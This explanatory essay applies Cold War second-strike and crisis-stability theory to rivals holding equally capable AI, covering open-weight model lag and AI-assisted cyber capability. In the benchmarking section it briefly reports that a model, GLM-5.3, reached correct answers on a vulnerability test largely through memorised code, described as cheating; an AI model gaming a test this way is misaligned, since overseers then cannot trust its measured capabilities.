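# Second-strike survivability and deterrence among actors holding equally capable AI

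## What is a second strike, and why does it matter when rivals hold equally capable AI?

Advocates of spreading advanced artificial intelligence (AI) widely often argue that if everyone has the same powerful AI, nobody will dare attack, because every victim could hit back with tools as good as the attacker's. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, makes a version of this argument in his case for universal access.

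The claim that equally capable AI would keep rivals from attacking one another borrows its logic from nuclear strategy. There, a victim deters an attacker only if it could still do serious harm after the attack, in what is called a second strike. Two rivals with identical weapons each have good reason to strike first if either could destroy the other's weapons in a single blow. Whether equally capable AI would deter attacks therefore depends on what an attack would leave working.

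### Deterrence and the two strikes

Deterrence means dissuading an attack by threatening harm that the attacker would not accept. On the usual account, Soviet leaders did not attack American cities because they expected to lose their own. Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) gives deterrence a central role in explaining why the two superpowers never fought a total war.

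A first strike is an opening attack meant to leave the victim unable, or much less able, to retaliate, as when state A fires at all of state B's missile bases at once. A second strike is the victim's retaliation, as when B launches the missiles that A failed to destroy. B has a second-strike capability if those missiles could do damage that A would find unacceptable. Survivability is the share of B's means of retaliation that would remain usable after a first strike. If B has 100 missiles and 15 would still work, its survivability is 15 per cent. Whether 15 missiles are enough depends on how much damage they could do and how much A would accept.

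Strategists also sort attacks by target. A counterforce attack hits the opponent's weapons and the systems that command them, such as silos and launch centres. An attack on cities kills people and wrecks the economy but leaves the missiles intact. In deterrence theory, the threat to cities keeps the peace, so the ability to destroy weapons endangers it, because a side that loses its missiles can no longer make that threat. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a successful counterforce first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours.

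The last distinction is between pre-emptive and preventive strikes, which differ in motive. A state strikes pre-emptively because it believes the other side is about to attack. Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967 is the textbook example, although historians still dispute how near Egypt was to attacking. A state strikes preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, years before Iraq could have built a bomb. If rivals' AI stayed equally capable, much of the motive for preventive attack would disappear, because nobody would be pulling ahead. But equal capability would not by itself reassure a government that expects an imminent attack.

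### A force that outlasts its bases

Submarines at sea are the standard example of a survivable force. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater stops radar almost completely, so searchers have to listen for very quiet machines in a noisy ocean. Submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater.

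Winter-Levy points out that Britain relies solely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent and always keeps at least one on patrol. An enemy that destroyed every British port, airfield and command post could still be struck by that submarine. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, though that figure fits the largest submarines better than the British ones. An attacker that missed even one could therefore face large-scale retaliation.

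However, the type of weapon doesn't guarantee that it will survive. Both superpowers had missile submarines, but the American ones were much safer. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well because they were noisier and had to reach the open ocean through narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, whereas American submarines had direct access to it.

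### Three ways to remove a second strike

Lalwani describes three ways a state could stop a rival from retaliating. It could destroy the whole arsenal (a "splendid first strike"), which would require locating every silo, mobile launcher and submarine. It could block the order to fire by disabling nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, carry decisions and transmit launch orders. Or it could build missile defences good enough to intercept whatever the rival managed to launch.

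These methods act on successive stages of one process, so partial successes multiply. Let *N* be the number of warheads the victim owns, *s* the share that survives the attack, *c* the share of survivors whose crews receive a valid order, and *p* the share of those launched that get through the defences. The number that land is then

R = N × s × c × p.

If a first strike destroys 90 per cent of a state's 200 warheads, 20 survive. If the attacker's cyber operation then cuts contact with half of those, and its missile defences intercept half of the warheads launched, 5 land. The cyber operation and the missile defences together reduce the retaliation by three-quarters, even though each is only 50 per cent effective.

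The average can mislead, though, because communication failures tend to be all or nothing. If the attack on the command network is equally likely to cut off every surviving crew or none of them, the expected number is still 5, but the actual number is either 0 or 10. An attacker willing to accept 5 might not risk 10, and the victim has an even chance of being unable to retaliate at all.

Deterrence therefore depends in large part on what each side believes. Anna Miskelley, in American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, notes that the incentive to strike first grows when an aggressor surmises that the defender has no second strike, whether or not the surmise is correct. Doubt can also restrain an attacker. Lalwani asks whether an American president would simply take an AI system's word if it claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

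### What "equally capable" can mean

Rivals do not have to be equal to deter each other. Winter-Levy gives the example of the United States, which has an economy some 15 times larger than Russia's and far superior conventional forces, yet can push Russia only so far on matters Russia cares about enough. Equality also does not guarantee deterrence, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued about symmetrical nuclear arsenals.

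Two actors are usually described as having equally capable AI if the models they can use perform about equally well on the same tasks. But even two actors running the same model could differ in at least four ways that matter in a conflict.

Computing power is the easiest to count. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the share of the world's AI computing power that has landed in the United States since 2022 at 72 per cent, and China's at about 10. An actor with seven times the computing power can run seven times as many copies of a model, or let it try seven times as often. Suppose that one attempt at some intrusion succeeds one time in ten. Seven independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. (Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks a skill will go on lacking it, so the true advantage is smaller.)

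What a model can do also depends partly on the skill of the people using it. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. They could not get it to do the same to Chrome, but thought better prompting might change that.

Another difference is access, a working entry into an opponent's network that is obtained in advance and lost if the opponent finds or repairs it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts its simulated attacks at the point of initial network access. A state that has spent years planting such entries starts a real conflict from there, while a rival with the same model may still be outside, with perhaps only hours to get in.

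Finally, the harm a cyberattack does depends on how much the target relies on digital systems. A country whose hospitals, payments and power stations all run over networks has far more to lose than one where little is online. Threatening the less connected country with cyber retaliation may not deter it much, however capable the AI behind the threat.

### Shared weights and rival laboratories

Model parity could come about in two ways. A developer may publish a model's weights, which are its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Everyone who downloads this open-weight model has the same model, and the developer cannot take it back. Alternatively, rival laboratories may train separate models that reach a similar level and keep the weights private.

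Parity of the second kind already exists, at least intermittently. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scores between 166 and 169 in *The Epoch Brief*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record. A joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic may be stronger evidence of parity. Researchers at the two companies, each testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

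But all three laboratories are American, and OpenAI and Anthropic both reported their findings to the US government. Commercial rivals under one government are not in the same position as hostile states. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (November 2026) makes the international comparison on another index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, where Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Kimi is also the strongest open-weight model, so the gap between open and closed models is currently much the same as the gap between publicly available Chinese and American models.

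### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have measured that gap in time by asking when the best closed models were roughly as capable as an open model is now. Epoch AI, which produces the Capabilities Index, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) use general scores built from many benchmarks. AISI tests only cyber tasks. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs both general and cyber evaluations.

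| Date | Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | Best on each day, January to May | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months, from release dates |
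| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months, from release dates |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The figures are less certain than they look because they depend on the criterion and date of measurement. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, which is generous. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would raise the average lag from four months to six. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed, because the lag grows daily until the next open release.

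The cyber rows are not evidence that the gap widened between July and October, because AISI counted from one release date to another, while Mantell and Stewart counted back from the present. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it saw through most of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that it could grow to nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting out advanced chips and American laboratories make it harder to train other models on their models' outputs. That forecast is partly based on reports of delayed releases, and no one has yet measured such a gap.

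A more serious difficulty is that closed laboratories do not release everything, as Epoch AI and Raschka both warn. The cryptographic discoveries came from models that no public index covers. Laboratories also limit who can use some of the models they do release. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, to approved security customers.

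Public benchmarks probably also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compares public with private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it allows that outside companies hosting open models may degrade them and so inflate the private figure. Memorisation can also distort scores. When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on spotting vulnerabilities planted in open-source code, memorised code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this casts doubt on the absolute scores more than on the gap. A smaller error favours closed models, since AISI made no special effort to draw out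 the best performance from open models and thinks it slightly underrated them.

All of these tests also measure attack under easy conditions. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. None of the tests in the table begins by destroying a model's servers, cutting its connections or closing its entries into the opponent's network, and then measures how well it can still retaliate.

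## Why were equal nuclear arsenals not enough to make deterrence stable?

By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union could each attack the other with hydrogen bombs, and most Western commentators concluded that neither would dare. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Patrick Blackett, a British Nobel laureate who had worked on military planning in the Second World War, asked how little the West could spend and still prevent a general war.

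Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, thought it dangerous to assume that equal arsenals would prevent war. His *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, argues that both sides could have thermonuclear weapons and still be close to war, because a surprise attack might destroy the weapons the victim needed to retaliate. One old bomber with one old bomb could wreck many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

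### Bombers on the ground

Wohlstetter had spent the early 1950s studying where the Air Force should keep its bombers. Bases near the Soviet Union reduced the cost of flying bombers to their targets, which rises steeply with distance, but they were also easy for Soviet forces to reach. He estimated that the Soviets could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield on them as on bases in the United States, with far less warning. Early in the decade the Air Force decided to bring many of its bombers home and use the foreign bases chiefly for refuelling. More of its bombers would then have survived an attack, even though it had no more aircraft than before.

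Wohlstetter thought the United States was repeating an earlier mistake when it arranged to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The missiles would be within easy range of Soviet forces, apparently without blast shelters, and crews could not keep them fuelled for long because they used liquid oxygen. The United States could have used them to strike first, but could hardly have fired them after a Soviet attack. Although they seemed a fitting answer to Soviet rockets, Wohlstetter warned that such a force was more likely to provoke a war than deter one.

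Wohlstetter also attacked the belief that a handful of bombs would be enough to deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if Russia had 10,000 missiles and the United States only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that only cratering could destroy, he put the chance of any one surviving at about one in a million. With 1,000 missiles aimed at each shelter, this holds even if each missile has only a 1.4 per cent chance of destroying it.

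### The six hurdles

Wohlstetter argues that a force must clear six hurdles in turn to strike back, and that each type of weapon has trouble with at least one of them.

1. **Peacetime operation.** The force must run for years at a bearable cost without accidents or false alarms. Keeping armed bombers in the air, or driving missiles around European roads, would make them harder to destroy but would raise the risk of an accident.
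2. **Surviving the attack.** Submarines and sheltered missiles do well here. Bombers on ground alert do badly against missiles fired from the sea, which arrive with little warning.
3. **Deciding to retaliate and communicating the decision.** Submarines and airborne bombers, so good at surviving, have severe problems at this point, because an enemy can jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres.
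4. **Reaching enemy territory with enough fuel.** Most American bombers of the early 1960s could not complete a mission without some use of bases abroad.
5. **Getting past fighters and missile defences.** Small missiles such as Minuteman and Polaris are easier to hide or move, but carry fewer decoys.
6. **Destroying the target in spite of shelters and evacuation.** Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. With strong shelters the attacker would need about 60.

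If 80 per cent of the weapons cleared each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third would succeed. An attacker can also study the hurdles in advance and concentrate on the one the victim clears least well. Wohlstetter rejected the argument that uncertainty protects the victim, because the attacker chooses when to strike and knows its own missiles better than the victim does.

Protecting bombers from attack can be prohibitively expensive. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing about $16 million might destroy it. Spreading the bombers across more bases would not help for long if the enemy could add missiles more cheaply than the United States could add bases.

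### Symmetry and stability

According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Thomas Schelling acknowledged that Wohlstetter's paper profoundly influenced his thinking. Schelling's chapter on surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) gives the general form of the argument. Two states that can each obliterate the other by attacking first may not be able to do so after being attacked. Schelling wrote that mutual deterrence consists in "the stability of the balance", not "the sheer equality or symmetry in the situation". The balance is stable only if neither side, by striking first, can destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

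Schelling and Wohlstetter both used the gunfights of Western films to explain why equal arsenals were not enough. Two men with identical revolvers are equally armed, but each has reason to shoot first. If both could be sure of surviving long enough to fire back accurately, neither would gain anything by drawing early.

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university handout, describes a way to measure this instability. For each side, it subtracts the damage that side could do by striking second from the damage it could do by striking first, then multiplies the two differences. If both sides could do great harm by striking first but little by striking second, the product is large, even if their positions are identical. The product is zero if neither side would lose any striking power by waiting. It is also zero if only one side's forces are vulnerable, so it measures the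 danger that arises from mutual fear but not the temptation to disarm a weaker rival.

Schelling argued that 200 bombers safe from attack may be as useful for retaliation as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of surviving. An air defence that gave Chicago a 50-50 chance would do little to reassure its inhabitants, but one that saved a large part of the bomber force might be enough to prevent the war. He even counted weapons that can kill only people as defensive, and thought the most dangerous weapons were those that could destroy other weapons but could not survive an attack. He therefore wanted both superpowers to have missile submarines. He thought the US Navy had to look for ways of detecting Soviet submarines, if only to learn how to hide its own, but that Americans should hope it would find none.

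Schelling took one objection seriously. If neither side could disarm the other, Moscow might not believe an American threat to start a nuclear war over an attack on an ally, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. He answered that smaller acts of retaliation would become more believable, since each side would have less reason to mistake them for the start of an all-out attack.

### Equal arsenals, different incentives

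Stability depends on the number of missiles as well as their safety. Schelling supposed that a state needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. If the defender started with 200, the attacker would have to fire just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. Against 400 it would need more than 800, or two for each of the defender's missiles, and against 800 more than 2,400, or three for each. On these assumptions, which Schelling called greatly simplified, larger equal arsenals are more stable than small ones, and cutting both sides' weapons by the same amount can make a first strike easier.

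It also assumed one warhead per missile. In the 1970s both superpowers put several warheads on a single missile, each with its own target, and the calculation changed. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Each side has 1,000 missiles in 1,000 silos, and each warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at with probability 0.8. If the attacker sends *k* warheads to each of *N* silos, the number of missiles that survive is on average

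S = N × (1 − 0.8)ᵏ.

If each missile carries *m* warheads, the attacker uses *kN/m* missiles.

| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads sent to each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the attacker uses | 1,000 | about 667 |
| Missiles the attacker keeps | 0 | about 333 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 200 | 40 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 200 | 120 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker fires its whole force and the victim still has 200 missiles. Each missile fired destroys 0.8 of an enemy missile, so the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker keeps a third of its force and the victim has 40 missiles left, because each missile fired destroys 1.44 enemy missiles. The two arsenals are equal before the attack in both cases, but in the second each government knows that if it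 waits, it may be left with only 40 missiles. Schelling called the resulting pressure to strike first the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Real attacks would go less smoothly. The first warhead's explosion might disable the second, and an error in the guidance system would affect many warheads at once. The victim might also launch its missiles before the attack arrived, so that the warheads hit empty silos, but its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

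The 40 missiles that survived, 4 per cent of the force, would carry 120 warheads, enough to hit the attacker's 120 largest cities. Deterrence depends on that damage rather than on the share of the force that survived. In 1964 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, set the standard for this damage at a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry (National Institute for Public Policy, 2023). Whether 120 warheads would meet that standard depends on their size, but a government could find much smaller losses unacceptable.

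American politicians argued over this point in the 1970s. Critics of the SALT II arms treaty warned of a "window of vulnerability", in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American silos. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed more than 70 per cent of Soviet economic value. The critics answered that an American president would not dare to order this, because the Soviet Union would have kept enough missiles to destroy American cities in return. The third row of the table shows why this argument had some merit. But a Soviet leader who relied on it would have had to risk his country's survival on the president showing restraint just after a thousand or more nuclear explosions on American territory.

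### How the superpowers protected their forces

Governments hardened their missiles by putting them in reinforced underground silos. Schelling had pointed out that a missile that misses by two or three miles can still destroy a large city, but it might take several such missiles to hit one buried silo. Hardening lowers the chance that a warhead destroys a silo, which is 0.8 in the formula. If that chance fell to 0.3, two warheads per silo would leave 490 missiles out of 1,000 instead of 40.

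Mobility protected missiles by making them hard for an attacker to locate. Both superpowers put missiles on submarines, and in the 1980s the Soviet Union also put them on road vehicles and trains. But submarines made Wohlstetter's third hurdle harder to clear, because submarines hidden underwater are hard to reach with orders. Among other measures, the US Navy used aircraft that trailed long antennas to relay messages to them.

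The United States and the Soviet Union also spread their nuclear weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, which Americans call the triad. An attacker that learned to hit silos would be no closer to finding submarines. If it had an independent one-in-ten chance of neutralising each of the three, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of neutralising them all. The chances are not fully independent, though, because an attack on the leaders who give the orders, or on their communications, could stop all three at once.

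Some remedies needed the other side's agreement. In *Dædalus*, Schelling (1960) described a new kind of arms control that sought to make retaliatory forces more secure instead of reducing them. Limiting missile defences was an obvious way to do this. Suppose a country in the illustration had 100 interceptors, each certain to stop one warhead. They would stop only 100 of the 2,000 warheads in a first strike, but 100 of the 120 fired in retaliation, so the defence would most help the side that struck first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two defended sites, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site with at most 100 interceptors. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

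The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. By 2014 the United States had nevertheless reduced its silo missiles to one warhead each, which makes them less useful for a first strike and less worthwhile to attack.

None of these measures required equal numbers. According to *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Britain and France built forces large enough to get through Moscow's missile defences even after being attacked, and never tried to match Russia's arsenal.

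### Was the second strike as secure as strategists believed?

Wohlstetter had worried mainly about the vulnerability of American forces, but in 1960 Soviet forces were more vulnerable. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2015), describes how RAND strategists assumed that Soviet air bases were well hidden and protected, while American intelligence knew otherwise. It had questioned more than 300,000 people who returned from the Soviet Union after the war, flown aircraft over Soviet territory and, from the summer of 1960, photographed the whole country from satellites. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew of this work, reported that Soviet crews needed six to eight hours just to load their bombers. Wohlstetter's reasoning about vulnerable forces was sound, but it applied to Soviet forces more than he had realized.

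Most strategists later accepted that fixed targets could be found and trusted moving ones to survive instead. Long and Green argue that they trusted these too much as well. Besides the well-known tracking of Soviet submarines entering the Atlantic, they describe how the US Navy laid microphones on the sea floor to use a deep layer of water that carries sound for hundreds of miles. American submarines followed Soviet ones so closely that they collided at least three times in 1970. From the 1970s, longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay near home, where they were harder to follow. But Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the 1980s, recalled that the Navy still knew where each Soviet submarine was.

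The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to find and attack them. According to an official history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force, but the two pages that deal with the effort are blacked out. Long and Green infer from scattered sources that American eavesdroppers had some success in locating the missiles by radio. Even if the programme had met its goal, a quarter to a half of the missiles could have survived.

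Sceptics point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Long and Green reply that nobody had mapped the launch sites beforehand, that the Iraqis used couriers and landlines instead of radio, and that a nuclear strike requires a less exact location. The point about radio is less persuasive than the other two, which are convincing, because a nuclear state could also keep its launchers off the radio. Long and Green think few would, because isolated crews would be slow to receive orders and might need authority to fire on their own.

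Andrew Ross (2015), reviewing the article in *Article Review 41*, praised its research but warned that opponents would object to how often it relies on words such as "could", "likely" and "suggestive". He also thought that if Long and Green were right, the temptation to strike early in a crisis would be greater and rivals would have a stronger incentive to build more weapons. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would ever have worked, since it required more than finding the weapons.

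Keir Lieber and Daryl Press summarised their 2017 paper *The New Era of Counterforce* for the Belfer Center in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. By the formula used above, an attacker trying to leave only two of 200 silos standing would need 9,800 warheads at 9 per cent (49 per silo), but only 400 at 90 per cent (two per silo). Better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have also made mobile missiles easier to find. Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be destabilising, as Schelling's missile arithmetic also implied, and that the United States should improve its ability to destroy other countries' weapons.

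The two pairs of revisionists disagree about the past. Lieber and Press write that disarming attacks were nearly impossible for much of the nuclear age, though they too say that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. This seriously weakens any claim that nuclear forces in general are becoming vulnerable, because a state with secure submarines can retaliate even after losing every silo. (Whether AI will make submarines easier to find is a separate dispute.) The objection does less damage to Lieber and Press's narrower claim that powerful countries should still be able to protect their forces while weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle. A country with 20 missiles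 in silos and none at sea would be vulnerable even if American submarines could never be found.

Some strategists reply that a vulnerable arsenal can still deter, because even a small probability of retaliation is enough. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter in a volume from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes this optimistic view. That view is convincing for a government that could stay at peace, since almost nothing it might gain would be worth a 5 per cent chance of losing several cities. But Wohlstetter thought Soviet leaders might one day expect a disastrous defeat in a regional war, or believe that an American attack was coming. They would then compare the risk of striking with the risk of waiting, and striking might look safer.

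## When does a crisis reward the side that strikes first?

In a crisis, a government that does not want to fight a rival may still attack because it thinks the rival is about to, and the rival may be reasoning the same way. Thomas Schelling compared this to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he expects the other to, and each knows that the other can see this.

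In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of each other could lead two rational governments to attack. A small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side allowed for the other's fear and then for the other's fear of its own fear. Whether it grows depends on what each side would lose by striking and by waiting.

### What striking and waiting cost

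This example is simplified and uses invented numbers. States A and B are in a crisis, and each must either strike now or wait. If both wait, nothing happens, and A values this outcome at zero.

If A strikes while B waits, A gains *G*, the value of crippling a dangerous rival, but B retaliates with its surviving weapons. If B's whole force could do damage *D* and a share *s* of it survives, A ends up with *G* − *sD*. If A waits and B strikes, A loses *L*. If both strike at once, A loses *W*, which is less than *L* because A's missiles destroy some of B's before B can launch them.

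| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −L |
| A strikes | G − sD | −W |

Let *q* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B is about to strike. Waiting is then worth −*qL* on average, and striking is worth (1 − *q*)(*G* − *sD*) − *qW*. Striking is better if

q(L − W) > (1 − q)(sD − G),

which, after dividing both sides by (1 − *q*)(*L* − *W*), becomes

q/(1 − q) > (sD − G)/(L − W).

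The left side is the odds that B is about to attack. On the right, *sD* − *G* is what A loses by striking a rival that would have waited, and *L* − *W* is what A saves by not being caught waiting. Solving for *q* gives the threshold above which A should strike:

q* = (sD − G)/(sD − G + L − W).

Let *G* be 10, *D* 100, *L* 100 and *W* 60, so that *L* − *W* is 40.

| Share of B's force that survives (s) | Loss from striking a rival that would have waited | Threshold |
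|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | none (a gain of 5) | Striking always pays |

If 80 per cent of B's force would survive a first strike, A should wait unless it thinks the chance of B attacking is above 64 per cent. At 20 per cent survival, an estimated one-in-five chance of attack is enough to make striking first the better choice. Below 10 per cent, A does better by striking even if it is certain that B is peaceful, because the gain from striking exceeds the harm from any retaliation.

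The table probably understates the benefit of survivable forces, because it keeps *L* − *W* at 40 throughout. If A can destroy very little of B's force, A barely reduces its losses by striking at the same moment as B. If *L* − *W* were only 10 when *s* is 0.8, the threshold would be 0.88.

Suppose that B faces the same numbers as A. As long as *sD* exceeds *G*, mutual waiting is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects to be struck would rather lose 60 than 100. The same weapons can therefore lead to peace or war, depending on what each side expects. Once *sD* falls below *G*, only mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Both sides then lose 60, although both would have been better off if they had waited.

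### Unequal but safe, equal but exposed

The condition does not depend on how A's capabilities compare with B's. If two states have identical arsenals and each would lose 80 per cent of its force to a first strike, both have a threshold of 0.20. If instead B's arsenal is half the size of A's, so that every kind of damage B can do to A is halved, but 80 per cent of each force would survive, A's threshold is 0.60 and B's is 0.64. The unequal pair could get through a much worse crisis than the equal pair.

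A crisis is also dangerous when only one side is vulnerable. A Cold War strategist quoted by the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, warned that American vulnerability would tempt the Russians to attack and might also compel them to, because they might expect America to strike first to protect itself. The safer state therefore has to worry that use-or-lose pressure might push its rival to attack.

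The RAND economist Daniel Ellsberg published an early version of this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He called it the "critical risk", the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. He assumed that striking first was worth the same to them whether or not an American attack was coming. With the numbers above, his critical risk is (*sD* − *G*)/*L*, or 0.70 if 80 per cent of the American force would survive a Soviet first strike and 0.10 if 20 per cent would. Vulnerability matters even more in his version because a state that strikes in time avoids the enemy's entire opening attack.

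Ellsberg used the idea to criticise the plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe, which Wohlstetter had also attacked. The missiles would have made an American first strike more damaging without doing much to deter a Soviet one. Suppose they changed only the Soviet loss from being struck while waiting, raising it from 100 to 140. Even if 80 per cent of the American force would survive a Soviet first strike, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.64 to 0.47. Soviet leaders would also see that the United States had more to gain by striking, so their estimate of *q* might rise as their threshold fell. Like Schelling, Ellsberg preferred submarines and other forces that could survive an attack without adding much to America's ability to launch one.

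### How fear grows

A leader's estimate of *q* can change within minutes. Suppose a warning system detects 90 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of days without one. Suppose also that a leader in a crisis thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of attack today. Out of 10,000 such days, the system would sound the alarm on 90 of the 100 days with an attack and on 198 of the 9,900 without one. After an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is therefore 90 out of 288, or 31 per cent. That is well above the threshold for a rival whose force is 20 per cent survivable and well below the threshold for one whose force is 80 per cent survivable.

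In peacetime the same alarm would be much weaker evidence of an attack. If the chance of attack on an ordinary day were one in 10,000, an alarm would raise it to less than half a per cent. When a training scenario appeared by mistake on American warning computers in November 1979, no crisis was under way, and officers had time to check the satellites and radars directly. They found no attack. Ellsberg feared that if forces were vulnerable, attacking could be a rational response to the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces.

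Schelling's multiplier can work without any alarm. Suppose each government thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, such as a reckless leader. If the other government has no such reasons, there is an even chance that it would never strike on suspicion alone. Otherwise, it would strike first if it thought the chance of being attacked had reached some threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 60 per cent.

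At a 12 per cent danger, the few of these possible governments with thresholds between 10 and 12 per cent would strike. That raises the danger to about 14 per cent, at which those with slightly higher thresholds would strike too, and so on. The danger settles at about 27 per cent, more than double the original.

If no government held back on principle, the same 12 per cent danger would grow until both sides were certain of attack. But if the lowest threshold were 15 per cent instead of 10, the danger would stay at 12 per cent, because nobody would be frightened enough to act on it. Secure forces on both sides therefore make each side slower to act on a given fear and also keep one side's fear from increasing the other's.

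### Backing down

So far each side has had only two choices, but real governments can also give way. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell included this third option and constructed games that were completely stable even though striking first had advantages. He also identified four general conditions that together guarantee stability, which showed where instability could come from.

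The option to concede matters because it can keep A from striking. If 80 per cent of B's force would survive a strike, A might lose 30 by conceding but at least 60 by striking, whatever B is about to do. With those losses, A never strikes. It waits while it thinks the chance of attack is below 30 per cent and concedes if it is higher.

With 20 per cent survivability, the option to concede doesn't remove the danger. A waits below 20 per cent and concedes above 40, but between the two it does best by striking, because the expected loss from striking, 20 to 30, is smaller than the loss from conceding. Powell's reassuring result assumes that even a successful first strike would leave the attacker facing terribly damaging retaliation, so it does not carry over to cases where a first strike could destroy almost all of a state's force.

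The concession also has to prevent the attack. A government that has already decided to attack may ignore an offer to back down or think it is a trick. But if it planned to attack only because it feared being struck, a visible retreat would remove its reason. Leaders who can talk to each other quickly therefore have an advantage that the arithmetic doesn't include.

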